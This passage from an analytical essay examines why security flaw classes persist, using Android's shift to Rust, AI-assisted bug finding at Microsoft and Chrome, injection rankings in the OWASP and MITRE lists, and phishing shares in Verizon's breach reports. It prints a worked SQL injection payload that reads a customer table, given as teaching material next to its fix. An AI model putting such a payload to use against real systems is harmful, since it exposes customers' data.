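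For the absolute numbers, the 2019 figure comes from tamnd, whose notes for the programming language Mochi collect statistics of this kind. They give 223 memory bugs for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and extrapolated this to 36 for the year. Dividing by the shares gives a rough number for all other vulnerabilities:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bugs' share | 76% | 24% |
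| Memory bugs | 223 | 36 |
| All vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 293 | about 150 |
| Other vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 70 | about 114 |

The number of memory bugs fell by 84 percent, so the drop in their share of all vulnerabilities reflects a real decline. A rise in other vulnerabilities made the share fall somewhat further. If the number of other vulnerabilities had stayed at 70, the share in 2024 would have been 34 percent instead of 24.

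New code shifted to Rust more slowly than memory safety bugs declined. Vander Stoep tracks the net growth of Google's own Android code (lines added minus lines deleted). From 2020 to 2022, that growth was overwhelmingly in C++, with very little in Rust. C++ growth began to shrink in 2023. The two languages grew by about the same amount in 2024, and Rust grew slightly more in the first three quarters of 2025.

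Android now has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory safety vulnerability. It was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and programmers fixed it before it reached a public release. That gives an estimated 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

An estimate from a single bug is uncertain. If we treat finds as random events, one find is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6 finds, or 1.1 per million lines. The Rust code is also young, and people may have missed most of its flaws. But even if they have found only one in ten, the density would be 2 per million lines, which is 500 times lower than for C and C++. Age and luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

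Google has found one memory vulnerability in Android's unsafe Rust blocks, the part of the language that sceptics point to. These blocks make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, and would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities if they were as dangerous as C. Vander Stoep doesn't know exactly why the rate is so low, but notes that an unsafe block leaves most of Rust's checks on and that reviewers examine such blocks with extra care.

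An older kind of measure also worked in the CrabbyAVIF case. Scudo, Android's memory allocator, surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible regions. The overflow ran into one of these regions and crashed the program, so an attacker couldn't have exploited it on a phone with Scudo. Some Android phones lack Scudo because Google doesn't yet require other manufacturers to use it.

Rust may have spread through Android partly because it saved work. Google's programmers had to undo medium-sized and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and reviewing Rust took about 25 percent less time. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but the comparison still isn't a fair trial, because teams choose which jobs to do in Rust, and a new component is easier to write well than a change to an old one. Still, most security measures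 require programmers to give something up, and a root fix that saves work should spread faster than one that doesn't.

### How much of the decline was due to Rust?

Google attributes the decline to the mechanism in its simulation, in which safer new code stops the inflow of flaws while old ones gradually disappear. But Google first reported the decline in 2022, and by its own figures the net growth of C++ only began to slow in 2023, so this explanation seems incomplete.

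A rough check with the stock and inflow model uses Google's mean lifetime of 2.5 years and assumes a steady state in 2019 and equal search effort throughout. If the inflow of memory bugs then falls in a straight line to half its level by 2024, the number found each year drops by only 28 percent. If the inflow falls in a straight line to zero by then, the number found drops by 57 percent. To get close to the observed 84 percent drop, Android's programmers would have had to stop adding memory bugs almost immediately in 2019, but they were still writing a lot of C++.

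Something else must therefore have contributed. Google notes that the results were better than its simulation, possibly because of parallel work on making the unsafe code safer. If new C++ contained fewer mistakes per line in 2023 than in 2018, the number of new bugs fell faster than the amount of new code. The growth figures may also understate the change, because they leave out third-party code and because net figures don't show how much old C++ code was still being rewritten. Finally, 2019 may have been an unusually bad year. The yearly counts do vary, and the count of memory bugs rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributes to an unusually high number of vulnerability reports.

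Reported memory bugs in Android may have fallen because people looked less hard for them. The calculated rise in other vulnerabilities, from about 70 to 114, makes a general loss of interest less likely, though bug hunters may have turned to types that were easier to find. The count also depends on which flaws receive CVEs. Vander Stoep writes that Google will issue CVEs for flaws that Scudo could have stopped, for as long as some phones lack it. If Google later makes Scudo mandatory and stops issuing those CVEs, the count could fall without any change in the code.

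Chrome provides a rough comparison with Android. Google develops both, and it fuzzes Chrome heavily and has spent years hardening its C++, but Chrome moved to Rust later and on a smaller scale. Chrome's developers have since replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, and Google's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) mentions Rust in the browser process, the privileged part of Chrome that controls the rest. Even so, most fixes in a large Chrome update of October 2026 were for memory bugs. Fuzzing and hardening didn't reduce the share of memory bugs in Chrome as much as they did in Android, where they were combined with a large change of language.

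The low density of memory safety bugs in Rust code is good evidence that using the language prevents new ones. The evidence that Rust caused most of Android's drop between 2019 and 2024 is weaker, and nobody has published data that would separate its effect from that of safer C++. It also isn't clear that other companies could repeat the result, since Android had a well-funded team that controlled most of its own code. CISA, in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, expects the right balance of mitigations, hardware features and safe languages to differ even between products of the same company.

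### Has Microsoft's share fallen to fifty percent?

On 24 June 2025 the NSA and CISA released a joint guide, *Memory Safe Languages: Reducing Vulnerabilities in Modern Software Development*. According to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025), the guide reported that memory bugs made up 70 percent of Microsoft's CVEs in 2016 and that the share had since fallen to 50 percent. CPO Magazine's *New CISA/NSA Joint Report Reiterates Call for Memory-Safe Languages* gives the same two figures and attributes the lower one to "more recent studies". Neither article gives a date for the 50 percent figure or the number of bugs it is based on.

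Five months later, Microsoft's *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025) still put the share at 70 percent of the CVEs the company resolves each year. That sentence appears in a passage promoting the safer firmware of Surface computers and closely resembles the 2019 wording, so it may repeat the old statistic. The two claims can't both describe the same recent years. Without a published count for any year after 2018, the current share is unknown, but it is probably between 50 and 70 percent.

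Suppose that 50 percent is right. Applied to BeyondTrust's totals, the shares would give

0.70 × 540 = 378 memory bugs about ten years ago

0.50 × 1,273 = 637 memory bugs in 2025

The share would have fallen by 20 points while the number of memory bugs rose by two thirds. This estimate combines figures from different sources, so it shows only the rough scale, but a fall to 50 percent would clearly differ from what happened at Android. Tamnd's notes attribute the lower share to exploit mitigations, which seems doubtful because mitigations make flaws harder to exploit without removing them from the code.

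### What AI bug finding did to the counts in 2026

The counts for both companies have since jumped. Chrome 149 and 150, which Google released in June 2026, had 1,072 security fixes between them. The previous 23 versions, released over about two years, had 1,036 in total, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). By late July the year's total had passed 1,800, SecurityWeek reported.

Google attributes the surge to AI. *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system its engineers built in early 2026, in which Gemini searches Chrome's code for vulnerabilities. One vulnerability it found had been in the code for more than 13 years. It let an attacker who had already taken over a sandboxed part of Chrome trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer. This sounds more like a missing check than a memory error, so the new tools evidently find more than one class of bug.

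They do find many memory bugs, though. In *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, Arghire (2026) counted 163 memory corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs in Chrome 156, released in October. Together they account for 288 of the 353 security fixes, or 82 percent. This doesn't show that Chrome's share has risen from 70 percent, because the older figure covered only serious bugs and this one covers all the security fixes in a single update.

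The absolute number of memory bug fixes per version has certainly risen. The 23 Chrome versions before June averaged 45 security fixes each. Even if all of those were for memory bugs, Chrome 156 had more than six times as many memory bug fixes.

Microsoft's totals grew just as dramatically. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count by a small technology outlet from Microsoft's own data, found 5,552 flaws from January to November 2026, compared with 1,178 in the same months of 2025. Most of the increase came after June:

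| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June | 72 | 220 |
| July | 137 | 662 |
| August | 116 | 457 |
| September | 94 | 998 |
| October | 180 | 1,475 |
| November | 71 | 1,115 |

Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws. It is harder to tell how many of them are memory bugs, because the monthly summaries mostly group flaws by what an attacker could gain. For instance, 535 of the 1,093 flaws in November's main release let an attacker obtain higher privileges on a machine, which many different mistakes can allow. Microsoft wrote in May, in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), that the flaws AI was finding were "mostly within well-understood vulnerability categories" and in code that people had already studied closely.

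It is fairly safe to say that Microsoft had more memory bugs in 2026 than in 2025. At the old share of 70 percent, the 1,178 flaws of 2025 would have included 825 memory bugs. The 2026 total was 5,552 flaws, so memory bugs would have to make up less than 15 percent of them for their number not to have risen. Nothing suggests that Microsoft's share has fallen that far. Excel, Word and the Windows kernel, which are largely written in C and C++, were among the five components with the most flaws, although SharePoint and the database program SQL Server were too.

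A persistence curve drawn from CVE counts would therefore make it look as if memory bugs at Microsoft and in Chrome became several times more common in 2026. More likely, better tools are reducing the stock of old flaws. If so, the stock and inflow model predicts that the counts will fall back. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, sees the record numbers as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers. In September he predicted that the numbers would keep rising, and October set another record.

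No decline is visible yet. Microsoft's November figure was lower than October's but still the second highest of the year. Chrome's updates had fewer fixes in July and October than in June, but Google was releasing new versions more often by autumn, so the number of fixes per month may not have fallen.

Known exploitation has not grown as fast as the number of flaws found. Microsoft marked 21 of its 2026 flaws as exploited by the end of November, against 23 a year earlier. CISA added 41 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in those eleven months, up from 38 in 2025 and 34 in 2024. A persistence curve based on exploitation would therefore be almost flat for 2026, although the curve based on CVEs nearly quintupled.

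The surge also raises a question about Android's strategy, which assumes that most vulnerabilities in its old C and C++ code have already been found. At Microsoft and in Chrome, AI tools found hundreds of flaws in code that experts had searched for years, so more flaws remained than the earlier counts suggested. If the same is true of Android, whose published record ends in 2025, its count of memory bugs will rise again when someone searches the old code as thoroughly. The case for Rust would still hold, since the new code would still be safer, but the old code would have improved less than the fall from 223 to 36 implies.

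## What does injection's long run in the OWASP Top 10 show?

Injection flaws let an attacker's text act as a command, and every edition of the OWASP Top 10 since 2003 has listed them. Unlike memory bugs, which went decades without a practical fix for their root cause, SQL injection had one before the attack became widely known, so the lack of a fix can't explain why injection flaws have lasted.

### One query, written two ways

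Suppose a shop's search page finds products with a line of code that joins the visitor's search term to an SQL command:

```
"SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'"
```

If a visitor types "lamp", the database receives

```
SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = 'lamp'
```

The quotation marks tell the database where the search term starts and ends. An attacker types this instead:

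```
x' UNION SELECT email, address FROM customers -- 
```

The database then receives

```
SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = 'x' UNION SELECT email, address FROM customers -- '
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the search term after the x. UNION adds the results of a second query, which reads the customer table. The two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, so the leftover quotation mark causes no error. The shop has no product called x, so the page shows only customers' email and home addresses instead of products. An attacker who doesn't know the names of the tables can often guess them, or use the same trick to read the database's own list of tables.

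The parameterised version of the query has a placeholder where the search term was:

```
SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = ?
```

The program sends this command to the database first. The database works out its structure, which is one table and one comparison with a value still to come. The program then sends the search term separately. If the term is the attacker's text, the database looks for a product with that whole line as its name, including the quotation mark and hyphens, and finds none. The database has already interpreted the command, so nothing in the term can change it. This makes the parameterised query a root fix, but the fix relies on a separation between commands and data that, as David C argues, language models lack.

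Many programmers instead used escaping, which puts a special character before each quotation mark so that the database treats it as ordinary text. This mitigation is easy to get wrong. A query that looks up a product by number, as in WHERE id = 7, has no quotation marks around the number. An attacker can type "7 OR 1=1", which makes the condition true for every row and contains no quotation marks to escape.

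Even the root fix doesn't cover every case. OWASP's *A03:2021* (2021), the injection page of the 2021 list, warns that stored procedures, small programs kept inside the database, can still join text into commands. A placeholder also can't stand for the name of a table or column, so software that lets users choose a report's columns needs another safeguard, such as a fixed list of permitted names.

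### A fix older than the attack

In December 1998, the hacker magazine *Phrack* published what is usually cited as the first description of SQL injection. Its author, rain.forest.puppy (a pseudonym), showed how a website visitor could attach extra commands to a query on Microsoft's database server. According to the article, Microsoft didn't consider this a problem.

Parameterised queries were at least six years old by then. Microsoft's ODBC, a standard way for programs to connect to databases, offered them in 1992, and Java's equivalent followed in 1997. Their main purpose was speed and convenience, since a database can interpret a command once and run it many times with different values. By this measure, SQL injection has persisted despite an available root fix for its entire public history, about 28 years.

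That is a little harsh on the people who built websites around 2000. Many used the programming language PHP with the database MySQL, and PHP's original MySQL functions had no placeholders. PHP 5 introduced replacements with placeholders in 2004, but the old functions stayed available until PHP 7 removed them in December 2015, and many tutorials kept teaching them. PHP also had a feature called magic quotes, which escaped all input automatically. It gave programmers a false sense of safety, and PHP's developers removed it in 2012.

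Most languages still accept a query built by joining text, so programmers have to choose the safe form for every query. One lapse among thousands is enough for an attacker. Rust's compiler, by contrast, rejects most memory errors by default.

The most helpful change seems to have been that programmers stopped writing SQL by hand. In *Awareness for Web Security*, Wenz points to object-relational mappers, libraries that turn ordinary program code into database queries and normally use placeholders. He thinks they make SQL injection much harder but not impossible. *OWASP Top 10 2025*, an analysis by the security testing company NVISO, goes further and argues that with modern frameworks, a developer almost has to make an extra effort to introduce SQL injection or cross-site scripting.

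### Eight editions of one list

Cross-site scripting is a related flaw that lets an attacker put code into a page that a website shows to other visitors. If an online shop displays product reviews exactly as customers wrote them, a review can include a script that runs in every reader's browser. The script can act as that reader, for instance by changing the delivery address on the account. The mistake is the same as with database queries, except that the text goes into a web page.

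The table gives injection's position in all eight editions of the OWASP list, along with the positions of cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, an attack that makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests.

| Edition | Injection | Cross-site scripting | Cross-site request forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6th | 4th | not listed |
| 2004 | 6th | 4th | not listed |
| 2007 | 2nd | 1st | 5th |
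| 2010 | 1st | 2nd | 5th |
| 2013 | 1st | 3rd | 8th |
| 2017 | 1st | 7th | not listed |
| 2021 | 3rd | part of injection | part of broken access control |
| 2025 | 5th | part of injection | part of broken access control |

Injection ranked in the top three on every list from 2007 until the 2025 edition. Wenz writes that it had never ranked lower before 2025, but it did in 2003 and 2004. Those low positions don't mean that injection was rare, because both lists put unvalidated input first, a category that overlaps heavily with injection.

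OWASP has changed its ranking method too often for the column to show how injection's prevalence changed over time. The first two editions relied on expert judgement. For 2007, OWASP started from MITRE's counts of 2006 CVEs, and cross-site scripting came first. From 2010, OWASP ranked risks by combining how common a flaw is, how easily attackers can exploit it and how much damage follows. Injection then rose from second to first place, which it held for three editions. Less common but very damaging flaws rank higher under this method than under the 2007 one, so the rise is little evidence that injection had spread.

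The data changed as well. For 2017, OWASP asked companies about roughly 30 types of weakness. It then lifted that restriction and received data on almost 400 types for 2021 and 589 for 2025. For both of these later editions, OWASP measured prevalence from tests of applications and used CVEs only to score how exploitable and damaging each type is.

In 2021, OWASP merged cross-site scripting into injection, which Wenz calls a trick that kept injection near the top. The merger makes technical sense because the two share an underlying mistake, but it means that injection's rankings from 2021 on can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The 2017 ranking refers mainly to attacks on databases and operating systems, while the 2021 ranking also includes cross-site scripting, which is far more common and usually less harmful. The list doesn't show where SQL injection alone would have ranked in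 2021 or 2025.

Other categories have widened in the same way. NVISO counts 12 categories that OWASP has added over the list's history and only seven that it has removed, so OWASP has mostly made room by merging older categories. A broad category is harder to dislodge than a narrow one, so injection could stay on the list long after SQL injection has become rare. The list won't include prompt injection unless OWASP changes its mind, because OWASP has a separate list for applications built on language models. Prompt injection still ranks first on that list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

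### How much did injection fall between 2021 and 2025?

The 2021 and 2025 editions both include cross-site scripting and use similar methods, so they make a better comparison. *The OWASP Top Ten*, a page by the project's team, gives the number of applications for 2021. The other figures come from OWASP's data for the two editions.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in the data | 515,000 | over 2.8 million |
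| Types of weakness counted as injection | 33 | 37 |
| Applications tested for some form of injection | 94% | 100% |
| Applications tested for the average type | 47.90% | 42.93% |
| Highest incidence rate of any type | 19.09% | 13.77% |
| Average incidence rate of all types | 3.37% | about 3.2% at most (calculated) |
| Findings | 274,228 | 1,404,249 |
| CVEs | 32,078 | 62,445 |

OWASP calculates an incidence rate for each of the 33 types of injection flaw and then averages them, so the 3.37 percent average is not the share of applications with an injection flaw. That share must be at least as high as the rate for the most common type, which was 19 percent in 2021.

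The average for 2025 follows from the other figures. Each finding is one application with one type of flaw, so the rate is roughly the number of findings divided by the number of tests:

1,404,249 / (2,800,000 × 37 × 0.4293) = 3.2 percent

The true figure should be slightly lower, because OWASP had more than 2.8 million applications. The same calculation gives exactly 3.37 percent for 2021. For broken access control in 2025, it gives 3.8 percent, close to the 3.74 percent OWASP reports.

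On this measure, injection declined by less than a tenth in four years. The highest rate fell by more, from 19 to 14 percent, but it is less reliable because it depends on a single type of flaw. OWASP also gives the newer figure, 13.77 percent, for cryptographic failures, which covers different mistakes. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error. The companies that supplied data also changed between the editions, which could easily move an average by a few tenths of a point.

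Progress against injection explains little of its drop from third to fifth place. OWASP notes that injection kept its position relative to cryptographic failures and insecure design, which also fell two places. Security misconfiguration and software supply chain failures moved ahead of all three. Supply chain failures appear rarely in the data, but they have the highest scores for exploitability and impact, and half of the practitioners in OWASP's survey named them as the top risk.

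The near-doubling of CVEs doesn't show that injection became more common, either. The totals are cumulative, so they could hardly have fallen. They also don't seem to be comparable. OWASP worked with about 125,000 classified CVEs in 2021 and 175,000 in 2025. If the totals were comparable, injection would make up 30,367 of the roughly 50,000 added CVEs, or 61 percent, which is implausibly high. *Web Application Weakness Ontology Based on Vulnerability Data* (2022) sorted 13,346 vulnerabilities in web applications, where injection should be most common. Cross-site scripting made up 27.6 percent of them and SQL injection 9.9 percent. With the other common types that OWASP counts as injection, the total is about 44 percent. Part of OWASP's increase probably comes from older CVEs that it had not counted as injection in 2021.

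### Second place on MITRE's list

MITRE's annual ranking gives a very different impression. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and cross-site request forgery third. SQL injection has also been climbing. It rose three places to third in MITRE's *2022 CWE Top 25* (2022) and stayed there until 2024.

*Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, a set of lecture slides from Radboud University by Muhammad, Poll and Vranken, explains the contradiction. MITRE's list depends on the number of CVEs, while OWASP's depends on incidence and impact. They conclude that injection is declining by incidence but not by CVE count. They tentatively attribute the decline to better platforms and programming interfaces, and warn that trends in these rankings are hard to spot.

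An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose 1,000 companies each have their own web application, and the number with an injection flaw falls from 100 to 50. The incidence rate halves, from 10 to 5 percent, but the CVE count doesn't change, because flaws in a company's own website rarely get a CVE. Meanwhile, researchers look through thousands of small plug-ins that anyone can download, and injection CVEs for these rise from 500 a year to 1,000. Injection would double in MITRE's data and halve in OWASP's. Neither measure accounts for how many people use the software, so a flaw in a plug-in with ten users adds as much to the CVE count as one in a product that thousands of companies rely on.

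SQL injection's latest rise in MITRE's list, from third place to second in 2025, may have happened because MITRE split up the class ranked above it. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024) ranked cross-site scripting first, followed by out-of-bounds write (a memory error), SQL injection and request forgery. In 2025, out-of-bounds write dropped to fifth, and SQL injection and request forgery each moved up a place. That year, MITRE stopped converting detailed labels into a simplified set of 130. Two specific kinds of buffer overflow, which the old method had probably counted as out-of-bounds writes, now have their own entries.

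MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more SQL injection CVEs than the year before, and over 3,000 more for cross-site scripting, in a dataset of 39,080 CVEs. MITRE attributes the increases partly to the catalogue's general growth and partly to gaps in the 2024 classifications. The organisations that publish CVEs classified 67 percent of them themselves in the 2025 data, up from 53 percent, so flaws that would have gone unclassified now count towards a class.

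Known attacks have not grown comparably. Only four of the SQL injection CVEs behind the 2025 list were in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the same number as in 2024. Operating system command injection, in which the attacker's text runs as a command on the computer itself, ranks only ninth on the list but had 20 CVEs in the catalogue.

### Did SQL injection peak around 2010?

David C gives no figures for his claims that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites. The available data measure flaws more often than attacks.

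The early CVE record fits the first claim fairly well. *Tracking Software Security Topics* (2024), using data that run to about 2016, found that reports of SQL injection fell sharply after 2009, while reports of cross-site scripting went up and down. Better code may explain the fall, and the timing fits, since PHP programmers had been able to use placeholders for five years by 2009. But researchers may also have lost interest in a flaw that had become so easy to find that reporting it no longer impressed anyone.

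The counts later rose again. The catalogue gained roughly 1,000 SQL injection entries in 2008, the worst year of that period, and by 2025 MITRE's data show the count rising by about that much in a single year. Measured by CVEs, SQL injection has therefore had two high periods, the second higher than the first, rather than a single peak around 2010.

Garcia and colleagues report that a study of 2011 to 2020 by Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues consistently ranked SQL injection as the most dangerous specific weakness, with an average score of 76.68. The ranking formula was designed to give severity its proper weight, so SQL injection could stay at the top even in years with few entries. Injection's first place in OWASP's lists of 2010, 2013 and 2017 is likewise compatible with a decline in the number of flaws.

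The second claim, that SQL injection is now rare in websites, is probably right for typical sites. It agrees with what Wenz and NVISO report from years of testing web applications, and with OWASP's description of SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact. But the applications that companies pay to have tested are likely to be safer than the rest. No public source tracks how common SQL injection alone has been over the whole period, so nobody can say how far it has declined.

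Rare flaws can still do great harm. In late May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies and public bodies use to exchange large files. Its maker, Progress Software, published a patch on 31 May, but the group had already copied files from many MOVEit customers. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million affected people. Many of the organisations had never used MOVEit themselves but lost data through a supplier that did, such as a payroll company.

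The flaw behind all of this counts as one entry in CVE statistics, and it would count as one application in an incidence rate if anyone had submitted it for testing. SQL injection was about as old as the commercial web, and every programmer at Progress could have used the remedy. In March 2024, CISA and the FBI cited the attack in an alert urging software companies' executives to order a formal review of their code for SQL injection.

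### How Google made cross-site scripting rare

Cross-site scripting is harder to prevent by hand than SQL injection because a web page has many places where text can turn into code. A character that is harmless in a paragraph may be dangerous inside a link or a script, so text escaped correctly for one place can still be unsafe in another.

Google stopped relying on programmers to get this right. Christoph Kern, one of its security engineers, described the approach in 2014. Programmers build pages from templates, and the template system works out where each piece of text will go and escapes it accordingly. When a program has to insert finished HTML, the language of web pages, it uses a function that accepts only values of a special type, which marks HTML as safe. Only a few carefully reviewed libraries can create such values. If a programmer passes in ordinary text, such as a customer's review,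 the program doesn't compile.

When the compiler enforces safe handling of values, a programmer under time pressure can't forget to escape one. Google reports that cross-site scripting has become very rare in applications built this way. It applied the same idea to SQL, with a database interface that rejects commands assembled from user input. This evidence is Google's own, and Google had the advantage of controlling its programming tools and code, whereas most companies can't force every team to use one set of libraries.

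Parts of the method have nevertheless spread. According to Wenz, the popular frameworks Angular, React and Vue.js escape output by default. Since 2020, Chrome has supported Trusted Types, which lets a website forbid its own scripts from inserting ordinary text as HTML. Wenz noted in late 2025 that Firefox still required extra configuration to use it. Websites also have to turn the feature on, and older sites with a lot of careless code would have to rewrite some of it first.

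These defaults have not brought the CVE count down. Cross-site scripting has more than 30,000 entries in OWASP's data, more than twice as many as SQL injection, and it leads MITRE's list. A framework protects only the applications that use it, and most frameworks let developers turn off the protection for a particular piece of text.

### Request forgery left one list and climbed the other

Cross-site request forgery exploits how browsers handle cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a logged-in visitor. Suppose a customer logs in to a bank and then opens a malicious page in another tab. The page contains a hidden form that orders a transfer and a script that submits the form to the bank. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, as it does to any request to the bank, so the order appears to come from the customer.

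The usual fix is a secret token, a random number that the bank puts in each form it sends. The bank accepts an order only if the number comes back with it. The malicious page can't read the bank's page, so it doesn't know the number. At first programmers had to add the token to every form themselves, but web frameworks later began to do it for them. Ruby on Rails included the protection in new applications from 2007, and Django turned it on by default in 2010.

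Request forgery ranked fifth in OWASP's list in 2007 and 2010 and eighth in 2013, then dropped off in 2017. OWASP explained that many frameworks included defences and that testers had found the flaw in only about 5 percent of applications. Request forgery left the list ten years after the first of these framework defaults, a much faster decline than any in the record of SQL injection.

Browsers changed their defaults only later. In 2020 Chrome began to withhold cookies from most requests that one site triggers on another, unless the site that set the cookie asks for the old behaviour. In the bank example, the forged order would now normally arrive without the cookie, so the bank would treat it as coming from a stranger. This protects even websites whose owners have never heard of request forgery. There are exceptions. For example, the browser still sends the cookie when a visitor follows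 an ordinary link, so a badly designed site that lets a link change something can still be attacked.

In the CVE record, by contrast, request forgery has risen in rank. *Is the OWASP Top 10 list comprehensive enough for writing secure code?* (2020) put it tenth among the weaknesses reported from 2010 to 2019. MITRE ranked it ninth in 2023, fourth in 2024 and third in 2025. Between the 2024 and 2025 lists, the number of request forgery CVEs in MITRE's data grew by about 35 percent, from 1,301 to 1,750. The total for all 25 weaknesses on the list grew by 43 percent, so request forgery's share fell slightly. None of the request forgery CVEs used for those two lists were in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

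Much of the count probably comes from plug-ins for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. WordPress offers tokens against request forgery, but each plug-in's developer has to add and check them, as programmers everywhere did before 2007. Hobbyists wrote many of the tens of thousands of plug-ins. Patchstack and Wordfence, two WordPress security companies, are among the organisations that publish the most CVEs. The remaining flaws are therefore concentrated in software that never got protection by default and that researchers now search very thoroughly.

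## What does phishing's share of breaches show?

Phishing is sending fraudulent messages to get people to do something harmful, such as opening an infected file or typing a password into a fake website. In both the 2025 and 2026 editions of Verizon's report, it was the attackers' first step in 16 percent of breaches, excluding those that began with an error or a dishonest insider. Verizon writes that this share has barely moved in the past few years. Filters, staff training and sign-in methods improved during that time, but phishing still has no root fix.

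### Why phishing has no root fix

An accounts clerk has to read invoices from unfamiliar companies. Suppose she gets an email saying that a supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. She can't tell from the text alone whether it is genuine, because a supplier that really had changed banks would send almost the same email. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database never needs to run a search term as a command, but the clerk's job requires her to act on what other people write to her. Security writers see the same problem in prompt injection.

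Her company can require her to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before she changes any bank details. The call stops this fraud if she remembers to make it every time, but it doesn't help a colleague who receives a link to a fake login page. Like most other defences against phishing, the call is a mitigation.

### Two ways to count phishing

Older editions of Verizon's breach report count a breach as phishing if phishing played any part in it. Recent editions focus on how the attacker first got in. If an attacker breaks in through an unpatched server and then phishes an employee from a colleague's mailbox, the breach counts as phishing under the older measure but not the newer one.

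Phishing appeared at some stage in 13 percent of breaches (236 of 1,799) in Verizon's *2018 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 32 percent in the 2019 edition and 36 percent in the 2021 edition. The 2020 figure is uncertain. The summary of the 2020 edition gives 22 percent, but a chart in that edition shows a fall of 6.6 points from the previous one, which implies about 25 percent. The 2021 edition also gives 25 percent for 2020.

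The data series on social attacks, which manipulate people rather than machines, is longer and begins with Verizon's *2017 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2017). These attacks are mainly phishing and pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story and usually keeps up a conversation with the victim. The 2021 figure, from Verizon's *Results and Analysis*, covers only phishing and pretexting.

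| Edition | Any social attack | Phishing at any stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 43% | – |
| 2018 | 17% | 13% |
| 2019 | 33% | 32% |
| 2020 | 22% | 22% or 25% |
| 2021 | 43% | 36% |
| 2026 | 21% | – |

Much of the fall from 43 to 17 percent in 2018 came from a change in what Verizon counted. That year it set aside more than 43,000 breaches in which malware on customers' devices had stolen their logins. The two previous editions had included breaches from Dridex, one such family of malware. Verizon warned readers not to treat the resulting changes as a trend.

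The organisations that supply the data also change from year to year. Verizon's *Results and Analysis* (2019) notes that its analysts are not always studying "the same fish in the same barrel". The table therefore doesn't support a claim of steady decline or growth, but social attacks never fell below about a sixth of breaches in these editions.

As with memory bugs, these shares should be read alongside absolute numbers. Social attacks accounted for 43 percent of about 5,250 breaches in the 2021 edition, or roughly 2,260. In 2026 they accounted for 21 percent of 22,624 breaches, or about 4,750. Their share halved while the recorded number doubled, mostly because Verizon had collected far more breaches of every kind.

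### What changed when pretexting got its own category

Verizon made pretexting a separate initial access vector in its 2026 edition, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. It distinguishes pretexting from phishing by the live exchange, in which the attacker can respond to the victim's doubts by phone or message. Companies need different defences against the two, since advice on spotting a suspicious email won't help a support agent whose job is to help callers.

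| First step in a breach | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting | not separate | 6% |

Credential abuse means logging in with someone else's password or other credentials. Verizon's new category changes how some of these cases are classified. If a caller poses as an employee, persuades the help desk to reset a password and then logs in with it, the old method could count this as credential abuse, because that was the first step on its list. The new method counts it as pretexting. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have been 16 percent in 2026 without the new category, so three points of its nine-point fall come from reclassification.

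The other three of pretexting's six percentage points may have come from entry methods that Verizon didn't list before, or partly from phishing, since Verizon says that phishing cases also overlap with pretexting. If all three came from phishing, phishing's share under the 2025 method would have been 19 percent. Phishing's share may therefore have risen slightly even though the reported figure stayed at 16 percent.

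Comparisons with earlier years are risky because the method changed. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) looked at "ways-in", which combine an attacker's action with the route used, such as stolen credentials on a web application. Credentials made up nearly 38 percent on that measure, but it is not safe to conclude that their share then fell by 16 points in a single year.

Verizon's best-known figure, the "human element", is broader still. It was 74 percent of breaches in 2023, 68 percent in 2024, 60 percent in 2025 and 62 percent in 2026. The first drop came from a new definition, because in 2024 Verizon stopped counting breaches in which insiders deliberately misused their access. With those included, the figure would have risen to 76 percent that year. The 2026 rise is too small to mean much, as Verizon itself says. The measure also includes mistakes, such as sending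 a file to the wrong person, so it can't show whether phishing is rising or falling.

### How much phishing might the share miss?

The growth of vulnerability exploitation should have pushed phishing's share down. Take 100 breaches from the 2025 edition, with 20 that began with an exploited vulnerability and 16 with phishing. For exploitation to reach 31 percent while everything else stays the same, it must rise from 20 breaches to about 36. Phishing's share is then

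16 / (80 + 36) = 13.8 percent

Phishing's share stayed at 16 percent instead, so phishing must have grown relative to the other ways in. By the same arithmetic, credential abuse would have fallen from 22 to 19 percent even with no fewer cases. This three-point fall accounts for half of the six-point drop that remains after the reclassification.

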